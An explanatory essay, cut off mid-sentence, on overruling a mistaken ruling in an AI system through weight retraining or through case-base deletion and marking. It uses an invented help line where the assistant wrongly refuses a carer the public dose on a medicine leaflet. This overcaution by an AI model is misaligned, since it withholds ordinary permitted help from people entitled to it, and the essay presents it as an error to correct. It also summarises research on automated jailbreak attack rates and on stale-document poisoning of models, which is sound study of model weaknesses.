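# Overruling a bad precedent in an AI system: changing the model's weights or deleting the record

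## Where an AI system keeps a ruling

Many organisations now let a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer customers and decide routine requests under a written policy. Eventually a request arrives that the policy does not settle. Someone decides it, and that decision guides the answer to the next request of the same kind. Lawyers call such a decision a precedent, and a plainer word for it is a ruling.

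A court can overrule an earlier ruling that turns out to be wrong, declaring that it no longer governs and usually saying what replaces it. Erasing a ruling is a separate aim, which is to make an AI system behave as if nobody had ever made the ruling. What overruling requires in an AI system depends on where the ruling is stored. One place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The other is a case base, a store of written rulings that the system searches for relevant ones when a request comes in.

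### Why follow a past ruling at all

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing judges with AI models, starts from an old dictionary definition of a precedent as an earlier case that people may take as an example or as a rule for later ones. A later reader can therefore rely on the facts of the case or on the rule the ruling lays down, and these can lead to different decisions. Courts in the English and American tradition add an obligation, *stare decisis*, under which a judge follows an earlier decision even where she would have decided otherwise. In the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, the US Supreme Court described this obligation as a norm but not "an inexorable command".

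One reason to accept such a constraint is fairness, since two people who bring the same request should get the same answer regardless of who handles it. Another is predictability. In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) argue that a business building on a model can reliably learn how the model will apply a vague rule to the firm's own case only by running into the failure.

Written rules also leave some cases undecided. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, point out that rules use imprecise language and that decision-makers read the same words differently in borderline cases. OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares it to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and so needs explicit rulings alongside it.

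The drawback is that a system which follows its past rulings also repeats its past mistakes, and does so consistently.

### A pharmacy help line

In an invented example, a pharmacy help line uses a language model as its assistant. A carer asks for the maximum dose printed on her father's medicine leaflet. In Ruling 12, the help line's reviewers decide that the assistant should refuse because she is not the patient. Some months later, a review panel decides that Ruling 12 was wrong and overrules it, because the leaflet comes in every box, anybody may read it, and a carer who cannot get the figure may guess. From now on, the assistant should give the carer the printed dose.

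By then other texts depend on the old ruling. In Ruling 19, a teacher asked about a pupil's inhaler, and the reviewers refused her, citing Ruling 12. Somebody has also summarized the refusals in one line, "discuss medicines only with the patient", which doesn't mention Ruling 12.

The panel wants to keep Ruling 15, which holds that the father's private prescription record is confidential. The case closely resembles Ruling 12, since in both a relative asks about a medicine and the patient is not on the line. But the leaflet in Ruling 12 is public, while the prescription record is private. A correction that made the assistant more forthcoming with relatives in general would fix Ruling 12 but also undo Ruling 15.

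### A ruling in the weights

To put Ruling 12 into the weights, a developer turns it into training examples, each pairing a question with the answer the ruling calls for. One example would do little. The developer would normally write or generate many, varying the relative, the medicine and the wording. For each example a program computes a loss *L*, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the wanted answer. It then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

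θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for a small step size. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. After thousands of steps, each weight reflects many examples and each example has affected many weights, so no single weight holds Ruling 12. Nobody can simply subtract its effect afterwards either, because every later step depended on weights that Ruling 12 had already changed. Model editing and unlearning, two families of methods for altering a trained model, are attempts to overcome these difficulties.

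Caputo treats training data as the counterpart of precedent because both consist of past instances from which a decision-maker extracts patterns to apply to a new case. He calls the weights "majoritarian", meaning that a model's answers tend to reflect the majority view in the training data unless further training counteracts it. If so, the panel's new decision has to outweigh both Ruling 12 and everything in the data that resembles it. The analogy with courts is loose in a way that matters for overruling, because a model can't reliably identify the training examples behind an answer, whereas a judge can name the case she is following.

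A small amount of well-chosen further training can change a model's behavior considerably, which qualifies the majority picture. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 500 harmful requests, along with a short safety principle and a few illustrative cases, and had them write out their reasoning and a reply to each request. They then trained the models on the results and tested them with the cases removed from the input, so that any effect had to come from the weights. For LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate of an automated attack on harmful test requests fell from 44% to 30%. Training on reasoning from long lists of rules reduced it only to 38%. For a second model, Deepthought-8B, the rate fell only from 84% to 79% with cases and to 80% with rules.

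These cases illustrated broad categories of harm, and nobody had ruled on them as a panel rules on a carer's question. The experiment is good evidence that training on examples built from cases changes a model's behaviour on requests outside the training set, but weak evidence of how faithfully a model learns a particular ruling.

Written guidance also reaches commercial models through training. Joe Carlsmith (2026) helped write Anthropic's constitution, which describes the intended values and behaviour of its model Claude. In a talk at Yale Law School, he said that such a document can serve as instructions to the model, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data.

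### A ruling in a case base

The alternative leaves the weights alone and stores each ruling as text. An entry in the store, called a record, contains the facts of the case and the decision. When a request arrives, the system has to find the records that resemble it, a step known as retrieval. A separate model, the embedding model, turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same to the new request. The system then scores each record *r* against the request *q* by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

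cos(q, r) = (q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖r‖)

where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²) is the length of the vector. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The system copies the highest-scoring records into the model's input next to the policy and the request, and the model produces its answer from all of it.

Suppose a son asks the help line for the maximum dose on his mother's leaflet. A real system would represent his request as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no readable meaning. This example uses three, which measure how much a text concerns dosing, a person other than the patient, and private records. Let the son's request be q = (2, 2, 1), which has length √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3.

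| Record | Vector r | Sum of products | Length of r | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling 12: carer, dose on leaflet | (4, 3, 0) | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 | 5 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
| Ruling 19: teacher, pupil's inhaler | (2, 6, 3) | 4 + 12 + 3 = 19 | 7 | 19 / 21 = 0.90 |
| Ruling 15: prescription record | (0, 3, 4) | 0 + 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 | 10 / 15 = 0.67 |

Ruling 19 has the largest sum of products, but it has the longest vector, and dividing by the length puts Ruling 12 first. A system that retrieves two records returns Rulings 12 and 19. Both are refusals, so the son will probably be refused too. The calculation does not include whether a ruling was right or is still in force.

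Designs differ in how they use the cases they retrieve. In a method first circulated in 2023, Chen and Zhang made past decisions binding. Their system retrieved the 15 nearest past cases and asked a language model, separately for each, whether it applied to the new case. The most common decision among the applicable cases became the outcome, and in a tie the nearest case prevailed. They tested the method on comment moderation for three communities on the discussion site Reddit and on toxicity ratings by two groups of people. In four of these five groups, the language model's decisions were correct 21 to 33 percentage points more often than when it worked from written rules. In the fifth, a forum where people ask others to judge their personal conflicts, the difference was not statistically significant.

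Making the past cases binding seems to have mattered. In a parallel version with human decision-makers, people who saw the same cases but could decide as they liked did no better than people given the rules, in those same four groups. A decision counted as correct if it matched what moderators and raters had decided, so high accuracy in a community with a bad habit would have meant reproducing that habit.

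A model that has old rulings only in its input can disregard them, but current models mostly follow them, at least on close calls. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a policy, a request and three past cases that were near-copies of the request, and changed only the recorded decisions. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a cooperative game after an update had removed the cooperative mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries when the three records ended in denial, and in all six when they ended in approval. Across 65 borderline requests under nine public policies, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

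The effect depends heavily on how closely the old cases resemble the request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, Yao and colleagues found that switching the decisions had an effect of 43 points when the old cases were near-copies of the request, but only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The facts of the old cases also had an effect, in the opposite direction. With the decision lines removed, DeepSeek approved the request 26 points less often when the facts of the old cases favoured approval than when they favoured denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside them. A record of Ruling 12 could therefore affect the son's answer through the carer's circumstances as well as the word "refuse".

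### Proposals for AI case law

Computer scientists have studied reasoning from stored cases since at least the early 1990s, but the proposal to steer language models this way is more recent. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) described how to build the store. They collected 33 questions people might ask an AI system about legal problems, many from a Reddit legal advice forum, and asked 20 legal experts in six workshops what would change their view of a good answer. When the case involved a mobile game company that sold user data, the experts wanted to know whether children played the game. A language model then wrote variations of each case by changing such details, and the plan was for members of the public to judge several styles of response to each. A complete entry holds the case and a judgement of which kinds of response are appropriate. Feng and colleagues saw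 it as an advantage that the repository stays outside any model, so different models can use it.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) also wanted rulings to go into the weights. He imagined an "AI Court" that hears complaints against AI systems and publishes its decisions. Developers would add those decisions to the training data of new models, and the models would cite relevant precedents when explaining an answer. He conceded that constantly retraining deployed models was neither technically nor economically possible, and concluded that the rulings would mostly shape the next generation. As evidence, he cited a 2023 estimate that retraining some models could cost up to $10 million. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on chosen examples, costs far less, so his objection is weaker when a developer wants to change only one ruling.

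The proposal by Darmon and Reed, published in August 2026, would keep rulings both in models' weights and in a separate record. Each AI company would set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff. Users would flag questionable answers with a button, an AI system would sort the complaints, and the court would publish reasoned opinions on the few that raise a new question. The opinions would supply examples for training the next model and would also form a live collection that any model can consult. A bad opinion would therefore be in both the collection and the weights of every model trained on it, and deleting it from the collection would not change those weights. Darmon and Reed expect the court to re-examine principles over time, but they give no procedure for withdrawing an opinion that has already been used in training.

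Companies have taken up parts of the idea. OpenAI's Model Spec includes worked examples, mostly hard requests near a decision boundary, each usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply. These are close to rulings in form. In a February conversation, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) touched on a possible body of "case law" around Claude's constitution. Askell leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. In August, Frazier (2026) observed in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that AI did not yet have a formal process for resolving conflicts between values in hard cases. The technical components exist, but the institution that would make and overrule rulings is still mostly a proposal.

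### What a correction has to achieve

Whether Ruling 12 sits in the weights or in a case base, the panel that overrules it needs answers to the same four questions.

- Reliability: how often does the next carer actually get the printed dose, including when she words her request in a way nobody anticipated?
- Side effects: does the assistant still protect the prescription record under Ruling 15, and has anything else in its behaviour shifted?
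- Verification: how can the panel, or an outsider, establish that Ruling 12 no longer influences any answer, when they can only ever try a sample of questions?
- Persistence: does the correction survive when the developer trains the model further, or replaces it with a new one?

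## Overruling a ruling and erasing it

Legal definitions of overruling cover both parts of the panel's decision, the withdrawal of Ruling 12 and the new instruction to give the dose. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) defines overruling in US law as a later court's declaration that courts should no longer follow an earlier decision as binding precedent. USLegal's *Overruling Precedent Law and Legal Definition* adds that the later court establishes a different rule on the same point. Erasing Ruling 12 would do neither, and would leave the help line as it was before the first carer got in touch, with a written policy that did not settle her question.

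### Overruling and four neighbouring acts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, overruling developed as a limited exception to the duty to follow earlier decisions that lets some courts remove a decision's binding status because it was wrong. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one. To overrule itself, a court usually has to find more than an ordinary error, for instance that its earlier decision was plainly wrong. By the same logic, an assistant that gives one carer the dose by chance has departed from Ruling 12 without overruling it, so the ruling still stands.

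People also say that an appeal court "overrules" a trial court's judgment, and FindLaw's *Overrule* lists this sense beside the setting aside of a precedent. The clearer word is "reverses". A reversal changes the result for the people in the case. If the carer had complained the next morning and a senior reviewer had sent her the figure, that would have reversed the refusal. The panel instead changed the answer for later carers, and the first one may never hear of it. In courts, though, an overruling normally applies to the past as well as the future, so she could argue that she should have had the figure all along.

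A court, even a lower one, can distinguish a case by leaving it in force but declining to apply it to new facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new, narrower ruling must keep every factor in the old one and still support the old result. Suppose a carer shows that her father has authorised her in writing to manage his medicines. The reviewers could decide that the assistant should refuse to tell a carer the printed dose unless she has such authority. The carer in Ruling 12 had none, so the assistant was still right to refuse her. But the reviewers could not distinguish Ruling 12 on the ground that anybody may read the leaflet, because that was also true in Ruling 12. Relying on that fact would amount to saying that Ruling 12 was wrong, which only a body with the power to overrule may do.

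Vacating a judgment cancels its legal effect, often so that a court can decide the case again. If the help line learned that one of its reviewers had a conflict of interest, it could vacate Ruling 12 without deciding whether carers should get the dose.

Expungement is the destruction or sealing of an official record, most often of an arrest or a conviction, so that it no longer counts against someone. It protects that person but does not set a new rule for anyone else. The closest counterpart here is deleting Record 12 from the case base.

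### How courts mark an overruled case

An overruled case stays in the published reports. Murrill (2018), in *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*, lists the constitutional decisions that the US Supreme Court has overruled in more than 225 years. One is a 1977 decision, overruled in 2018, on the fees that public employees had to pay to unions they had not joined. Anyone can still read the 1977 opinion, but a lawyer who found it by searching for union fees could not tell from its original text that it had been overruled.

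Citators supply the warning by listing the later cases that cite a decision and labeling how each one treated it. Shepard's is one such service, and its main rivals are KeyCite and BCite. According to *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016), a red hexagon in Shepard's covers cases that a later court has overruled in part. An orange Q means that the case's validity has been questioned in a later opinion, and a yellow triangle covers milder treatment such as criticism or distinguishing.

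Citators' labels are often wrong. In a 2018 study, the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) reported negative treatment. He read the opinions to judge which labels were right. All three citators agreed on negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%, according to Kristina Niedringhaus's review of the study for the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Hellyer found that Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

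Agreement was low partly because the sample left out every pair that all three services had passed as harmless. Many of the disputed labels also concerned mild treatment. But each citator gave too weak a label to at least one of the four cases in the sample that the Supreme Court had later overruled, and one citator did so for three of them. Hellyer also traced how such a mistake can lead to wrong labels on other cases.

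Kirschenfeld found similar disagreement in 116 cases that KeyCite had marked with its milder yellow flag. Shepard's and KeyCite listed the same later case as the most damaging in only 31 of them. For one 1994 decision, KeyCite listed a later court as declining to follow it, while Shepard's listed a later court as criticising it. A third product, a simple program that searched for set phrases, found a statement that the issuing court had overruled the decision in 2003 on other grounds. Kirschenfeld doubted that 31 out of 116 was a good measure of reliability, because he had left out cases with a negative history on appeal, where he expected more agreement.

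The problem has not gone away. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that when the legal software company Filevine launched its own citator in September 2026, its product manager, who had a rival product to sell, still pointed to Hellyer's figures.

Language models can do some of this labelling, though stronger models have since replaced those in the published tests. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* tested several models on about 1,000 records, giving them the sentences around each citation. Of these records, 149 concerned an overruled Supreme Court opinion. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet both found more than 90% of the overrulings and scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises false alarms as well as misses. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested models on 239 of Hellyer's pairs. The best model chose an acceptable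 label out of five broad ones 79% of the time, but recognised only 70% of the cases that a court had invalidated. Zhang and colleagues set a harder task, giving models the full text of 236 overruling opinions with a median length of about 17,600 words. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly named every overruled decision in 73% of the opinions.

Citators and models both have to infer from prose what one court did to another court's decision. The help line can avoid most of this difficulty, because the panel that overrules Ruling 12 can set a status field on Record 12 the same day. The difficulty remains when a decision undermines an earlier one without naming it. UMKC School of Law's *Introduction to Online Legal Research (Westlaw and Lexis)* gives the example of *Davis v. Beason*, a Supreme Court case that the Court partly disowned in 1996. The case may in effect have lost its force many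 years earlier, with no notice in Shepard's.

### A formal model

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, model overruling as a filter that leaves the set of cases complete. Each case *s* consists of its facts, the court that decides it and sometimes a marker *l*, which means that the court may depart from its own earlier decisions in that case. A function *f* gives the outcome, 1 if the plaintiff wins and 0 if the defendant does. Every fact favours one side. A past case that the plaintiff won is relevant to a new one if the new case has all the past case's facts in the plaintiff's favour and no extra facts in the defendant's. The same test applies, with the sides swapped, to a past case that the defendant won.

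A case *s′* overrules an earlier case *s* if it meets three conditions:

- *s* is relevant to *s′*;
- *f*(*s′*) ≠ *f*(*s*), so the two outcomes are opposite;
- the court deciding *s′* ranks above the court that decided *s*, or it is the same court and *s′* has the marker *l*.

An earlier case binds a new case *s\** if it is relevant and comes from a court whose decisions the present court has to follow. The filter then keeps

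B(*s\**) = { *s* : *s* binds *s\**, and no case decided before *s\** overruled *s* }

If the present court may depart from its own decisions, those drop out as well.

In the help line example, "the dose is on a public leaflet" favours disclosure and "the person asking is not the patient" favours refusal. Ruling 12 and the panel's ruling have exactly these facts and opposite outcomes. Both are relevant to the son who asks about his mother's leaflet. The filter removes Ruling 12 because the panel ranks above the reviewers, so the help line tells him the dose.

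Tracking which cases have been overruled can change the outcome of a new one. In an example that Di Florio and colleagues base on the English courts, the Supreme Court decides for a plaintiff and later overrules that decision in a case with somewhat different facts. A new dispute then reaches the High Court. The overruled decision would be relevant to this dispute, but the overruling one is not. If the model filters out overruled decisions, the defendant wins under a recent Court of Appeal decision. Without the filter, the plaintiff would win, because the model gives priority to the highest court and the overruled decision came from there.

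Deleting the overruled decision would produce the same result in that dispute as marking it overruled, but the two methods differ when somebody asks about the past. A court decides a case *per incuriam*, roughly "through lack of care", when it overlooks a decision that bound it. In the model, this status follows from the cases themselves. In outline, a decision has it if it went against the latest binding precedent from the highest court and no equally good precedent supported it. The same court may later disregard such a decision, but a lower court must still follow it.

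Suppose a reviewer who had never read Ruling 12 gave a carer the dose a month before the panel met. He reached the right answer, but he had no power to depart from Ruling 12, so his decision was *per incuriam*. If someone deletes Ruling 12, his decision will look like an ordinary valid precedent. No carer suffers, since the panel reached the same answer, but an auditor checking whether reviewers followed the rulings in force at the time will wrongly conclude that he did.

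### Does deleting the record overrule the ruling?

The case for deletion as a way of overruling rests on three premises:

1. The record was the ruling's only carrier.
2. Without the record, the model decides the case the new way.
3. Nothing else repeats the ruling.

If all three premises hold, deleting Record 12 gets the next carer her answer, but later texts can easily make the third premise false. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted messages containing secret codes but kept summaries of those messages. A single question then recovered the code from a small model in about two thirds of cases.

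The first premise is false whenever the ruling is also in the model's weights. Darmon and Reed propose internal courts that would deliberately put every opinion in both the record and the weights. A developer could also do this accidentally by training the next model on logs of conversations in which the assistant refused carers under Ruling 12. And a model may have learned to be cautious about medicines before the help line existed. In each case, the model could still refuse carers after Record 12 is deleted.

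Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, devised a test to tell whether a deleted fact persists in a model's weights or can be recovered from its database. They used a small model of 382 million weights, whose developers had trained it to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. An entry might list Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. They asked each question under three conditions: with the database complete, with the fact deleted but retrieval on, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off. If the model still gives the deleted answer with retrieval off, the answer comes from the weights. If it does so only with retrieval on, retrieval has rebuilt the answer from other entries.

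Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights alone 0.11% of the time. With retrieval on, it still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases when using the database released with it, and in 13.6% when using databases to which Raeesi and Roed had added differently worded entries leading to the same answers. For example, after they deleted the entry naming Washington, D.C. as the capital, the system could still find one naming it as the seat of government. The model answered only about 33% of questions correctly when the expanded databases were complete, so deletion cut the rate of correct answers by little more than half.

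The reassuring figure for the weights does not apply to the help line, because ordinary language models have had no such training and do memorise what they read. Also, a model that has lost a ruling will still either give the carer the dose or refuse, whereas losing a fact may leave it with no answer.

Comparing the assistant's answers with retrieval on and off also works here. If, after the deletion, the assistant still refuses carers with retrieval off, the refusal comes from the weights or from the written policy, which remains in the model's input. If it refuses only with retrieval on, another record is causing the refusal.

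The second premise is doubtful even for a model with no trace of Ruling 12 in its weights. The reviewers made the ruling because the policy left the question open. Deleting the record reopens the question, and careful readers of the policy have already answered it wrongly.

The remaining records may also lead the model to the wrong answer. In the earlier calculation, the son's request retrieved Rulings 12 and 19. With Record 12 gone, it retrieves Ruling 19, about the teacher (cosine 0.90), and Ruling 15, about the private prescription record (0.67). Both are refusals, so the assistant may well refuse the son again, now partly because of a ruling about confidential files. If the panel adds a record of its own decision on the same facts as Ruling 12, and that record gets the same vector as Record 12, it scores 0.93 and ranks first.

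Erasing a ruling can therefore succeed completely without overruling it. Suppose the assistant would have refused carers even without Ruling 12. Once Record 12 and everything derived from it are gone, the system behaves exactly as if the ruling had never existed, but it still refuses to give the carer the dose.

Anyone who later finds the gap also cannot tell whether a panel overruled a precedent, an administrator deleted a record by mistake, or the question never came up.

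### Erasing the record or keeping it with a mark

The argument for erasing a bad ruling is that it cannot sway anyone who never sees it. Marking it as overruled helps only if somebody applies the mark correctly and the reader heeds it. Citators often fail to apply marks correctly, and a language model may not heed them. Yao and colleagues found that an old record can shift the answer even without its decision line. Some records also contain personal details that the help line has no good reason to keep.

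Apart from that last point, the argument supports only keeping the record away from the model. The help line can move Record 12 to an archive that reviewers can read but the retrieval system does not search. For the next carer, this works as well as deletion.

Keeping the record preserves the reasons on both sides. Murrill lists what the Supreme Court has weighed before overruling a constitutional precedent, including the quality of its reasoning, whether other courts can apply it, whether it fits related decisions and how far people have relied on it. A later panel can't weigh these factors without the old text. It also needs to know why Ruling 12 was overruled, because Ruling 15 is safe if the reason was that the leaflet is public, but in doubt if the reason was that the help line should trust relatives more.

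The help line also needs the record for audits. It may want to contact the carers it refused under Ruling 12, or explain to one of them why another carer got the figure a month later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a principle of consistency, under which two people in the same position should get different decisions only if the law changed in between. The marked record is evidence of that change. It also discourages reviewers from reopening the question, because a reviewer who is inclined to refuse can see that the help line already tried refusing and stopped.

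A defender of erasing can reply that the panel's own ruling could do all this by stating the old rule, the objections to it and the date of the change. That is largely true, so the new record is needed whether or not the panel deletes the old one. But restating the old rule puts the refusal back in the model's input in another form. Auditors would also have to trust the panel's account of a text they could no longer check.

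It is better to keep Record 12 in the archive with a mark on it and let the assistant retrieve the panel's ruling. Showing the model the marked record as well makes sense only if models obey the mark.

### What a mark would be in the weights

Record 12 is a separate object, so a status field can be attached to it. The effect of Ruling 12 on a model's weights has no separate location where a field could be attached.

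The nearest counterpart is probably a model that has learned the ruling's history. It gives carers the printed dose, and when an auditor asks, it can report that the reviewers once refused, that a panel overruled them, and why. A developer could train for this with two sets of examples, one of carers' requests and one of questions about the ruling. In a case base, a program can read the status field and keep an overruled record out of the model's input. But nothing comparable in the weights links what a model reports about Ruling 12 to how it treats carers, so a model could correctly describe the ruling as overruled and still refuse the next carer. If the developer managed to erase every trace of Ruling 12, the model could not report its history.

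A developer can also keep the mark outside the model, in a log of which training examples came from Ruling 12, which versions of the model trained on them and when the panel overruled the ruling. The log gives auditors the history and shows the developer which examples to remove or rewrite before the next round of training. It has no effect on the model already answering carers.

The developer can also plan for overruling in advance by training the ruling into an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the main model. If the panel overrules the ruling, the developer unloads the adapter and keeps the file, much as the help line would archive Record 12. But unloading the adapter has the same weakness as deleting the record, because it restores the model's behavior from before Ruling 12, and the model may have refused then too.

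## Whether models obey the mark on an overruled record

Suppose the help line leaves Record 12 where the assistant can find it, marks it as overruled, and adds the panel's decision as a new record, Ruling 31. The next carer gets the printed dose only if four things happen:

1. Somebody, or some program, writes the mark on the right record.
2. The search returns Ruling 31, or returns Record 12 together with its mark.
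3. The model recognises from the mark that Ruling 12 no longer governs.
4. The model's answer changes.

The last two are separate because a model can correctly label a document as out of date and still repeat its advice.

### What an unmarked record does

If the mark is missing, the model receives the old ruling as if it were still valid. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document leads to a wrong answer. They collected 317 real reversals, in which one official answer replaced another: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. In one well-known legal reversal, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, ending four decades of judges deferring to federal agencies.

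They first asked each question without any document. Where the model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt and computed

P = (answers that the document turned wrong) / (answers that were right without it)

In the mildest condition, the document had a heading with its year, and the prompt contained no instruction about the document. On medical questions, P was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models. Adding an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge raised P to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. On legal questions, the same instruction raised P from 17% to 20% for Llama and from 44% to 62% for Qwen.

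Larger and newer models had the same weakness. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 58 of 64 correct medical answers and 26 of 75 legal ones. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without help, but it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. It lost only 12 of 46 in law, though Ahmed and colleagues consider that sample too small for a reliable estimate. The models could generally use documents correctly. When six open models received the current medical document instead, each answered at least 86 of 87 questions correctly.

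The help line is probably at greater risk than these figures suggest. Its operators want consistent answers, so they will tell the assistant to follow the rulings it retrieves, and that kind of instruction did so much harm here. P also counts only questions the model could already answer. No model has learned Ruling 31 in training, so the assistant has less knowledge of its own to weigh against the old record.

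### Writing the mark

When a panel names the ruling it overrules, a clerk can set the status field by hand. A program that has to work out which old records a new one replaces often gets it wrong. The clearest evidence comes from memory stores, where AI assistants keep facts about users. If a user plans a hike and then cancels it, the store should mark the plan as cancelled, much as the help line should mark Ruling 12 as overruled.

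*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) examined the records four such stores kept on the same 40 invented users, whose changes of fact were known from human-written files. Mullick and Tüzün's own store, FR-Bank, marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as out of date, although the files accounted for only about 102. After 72% of the 109 replacements, it still held an active entry with the old fact. Mem0 overwrote old text with new, and a search showed nothing of the change except the time of the update. None of A-MEM's 23,186 links between notes led to an existing note, possibly because of how Mullick and Tüzün had set it up. Graphiti could mark a fact as no longer true but, as they used it, had no separate way to record a cancellation.

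A store with FR-Bank's faults might leave Ruling 12 in force and mark Ruling 15, which resembles it, as overruled. A capable model cannot fully make up for such errors. Mullick and Tüzün gave models a summary of a store that included the number of out-of-date entries and some of their names, but none of their content. They asked whether the store held anything that would make the answer to a question wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.82 with a correct summary and 0.71 with a summary built from FR-Bank's own marks. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.73 to 0.60. A simple program that compared the question with the listed names did about as well as GPT-4.1 mini with both summaries.

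*StaleBench* (2026) ran Mem0's updates with two language models, and the smaller one changed the labels on memories without rewriting their text. The search then returned text that contradicted itself for 65% of queries, compared with 3% for the larger model.

A program can also mark the wrong record as overruled. In *Knowing the Store*, one of the invented users decided not to go ahead with a launch. The program that assigned the reference tags compared words and ignored the "not", so it marked this decision as retracted and left the original plan active. Ruling 31 has to describe the old refusal in order to overrule it, so the same kind of program might mark Ruling 31 as overruled and leave Ruling 12 in force.

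A language model that reads the new decision should do better than a program that matches words. In an October 2025 test, Zhang and colleagues gave models three tasks using 236 pairs of cases, each an overruling opinion and a case it overruled. The models had to name every case the opinion overruled, confirm that it overruled a particular case, and answer the reversed question of whether the earlier case had overruled the later one.

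| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the true claim | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The two best models failed in different ways when asked to confirm an overruling. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. GPT-5 gave that answer for only three, but wrongly denied the overruling in 55. The high scores on the reversed claim are weak evidence of understanding. The correct answer was always "false" and the prompt included the year of each case, so a model could get full marks by comparing years or by always answering "false".

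In the naming task, models sometimes named only one of two overruled cases or picked a case that the opinion merely cited. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once answered that a 1914 opinion had overruled a 1925 case. Older opinions were harder, especially for GPT-5, which named the right cases for 82% of the pairs since 1954 but only 35% of the 17 pairs from before 1882.

All five models date from 2025. Demir and Canbaz's May 2026 study of citation labels used models of the same generation: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5-mini and a smaller Qwen3. There seem to be no tests of how well newer models recognise overrulings, but current ones would probably do better. Models should also do better on the help line's rulings, which are far shorter than Supreme Court opinions.

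A new ruling is harder to handle when it undermines an old one without naming it. Checking every pair of cases in the legal fact-checking benchmark *CaseFacts* (2026) for contradictions would have taken more than 25 million comparisons, so its builders had to narrow the search first. The help line adds rulings one at a time, so it can have a model compare each new ruling with every existing record and ask the reviewers to confirm any conflict.

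### Getting the mark to the model

The mark on Record 12 has to be part of the text that the program copies into the model's input. A separate status field does not help the model if the program doesn't copy it. Scientific papers have a similar problem, because journals often publish retraction notices separately. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one large collection contains about 12,229 papers that journals have since retracted. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

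The search may also miss the marked record. *Knowing the Store* includes 104 questions for which the store held a record that would make the answer wrong. A search for the five most similar entries returned that record for 54 of them. When a program also looked up the names of out-of-date items and fetched their records, the number rose to 85. A search that returned only the newest entry on each subject found none of the 26 cancelled plans. Missing a marked record does no harm in itself, but the search may return the same old content from an unmarked entry.

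Another approach is to hide marked records from the model, as FR-Bank does by default. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026), which introduced FR-Bank, tested it on 40 questions about plans that users had cancelled. Only 5% of its search results passed. Mullick and Tüzün say this was intended, since the search was supposed to leave out the cancelled plans. GPT-5.4 answered 37.5% of the questions correctly from FR-Bank's search results, the highest score of the systems compared, and 2.5% from Mem0's.

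The same paper casts doubt on that explanation. FR-Bank detected only 19 of the 40 cancellations and cleanly suppressed just two of the plans. Mullick and Tüzün conclude that GPT-5.4 answered correctly because it saw a plan and its cancellation together and worked out which one still applied. Neither the 5% nor the 37.5% figure therefore shows whether hiding old records works. The result does suggest that a model benefits from seeing the replacement, which for the help line is Ruling 31.

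A milder option is to rank old records lower. Ahmed and colleagues took the four documents most similar to a question *q* and gave each document *d* the score

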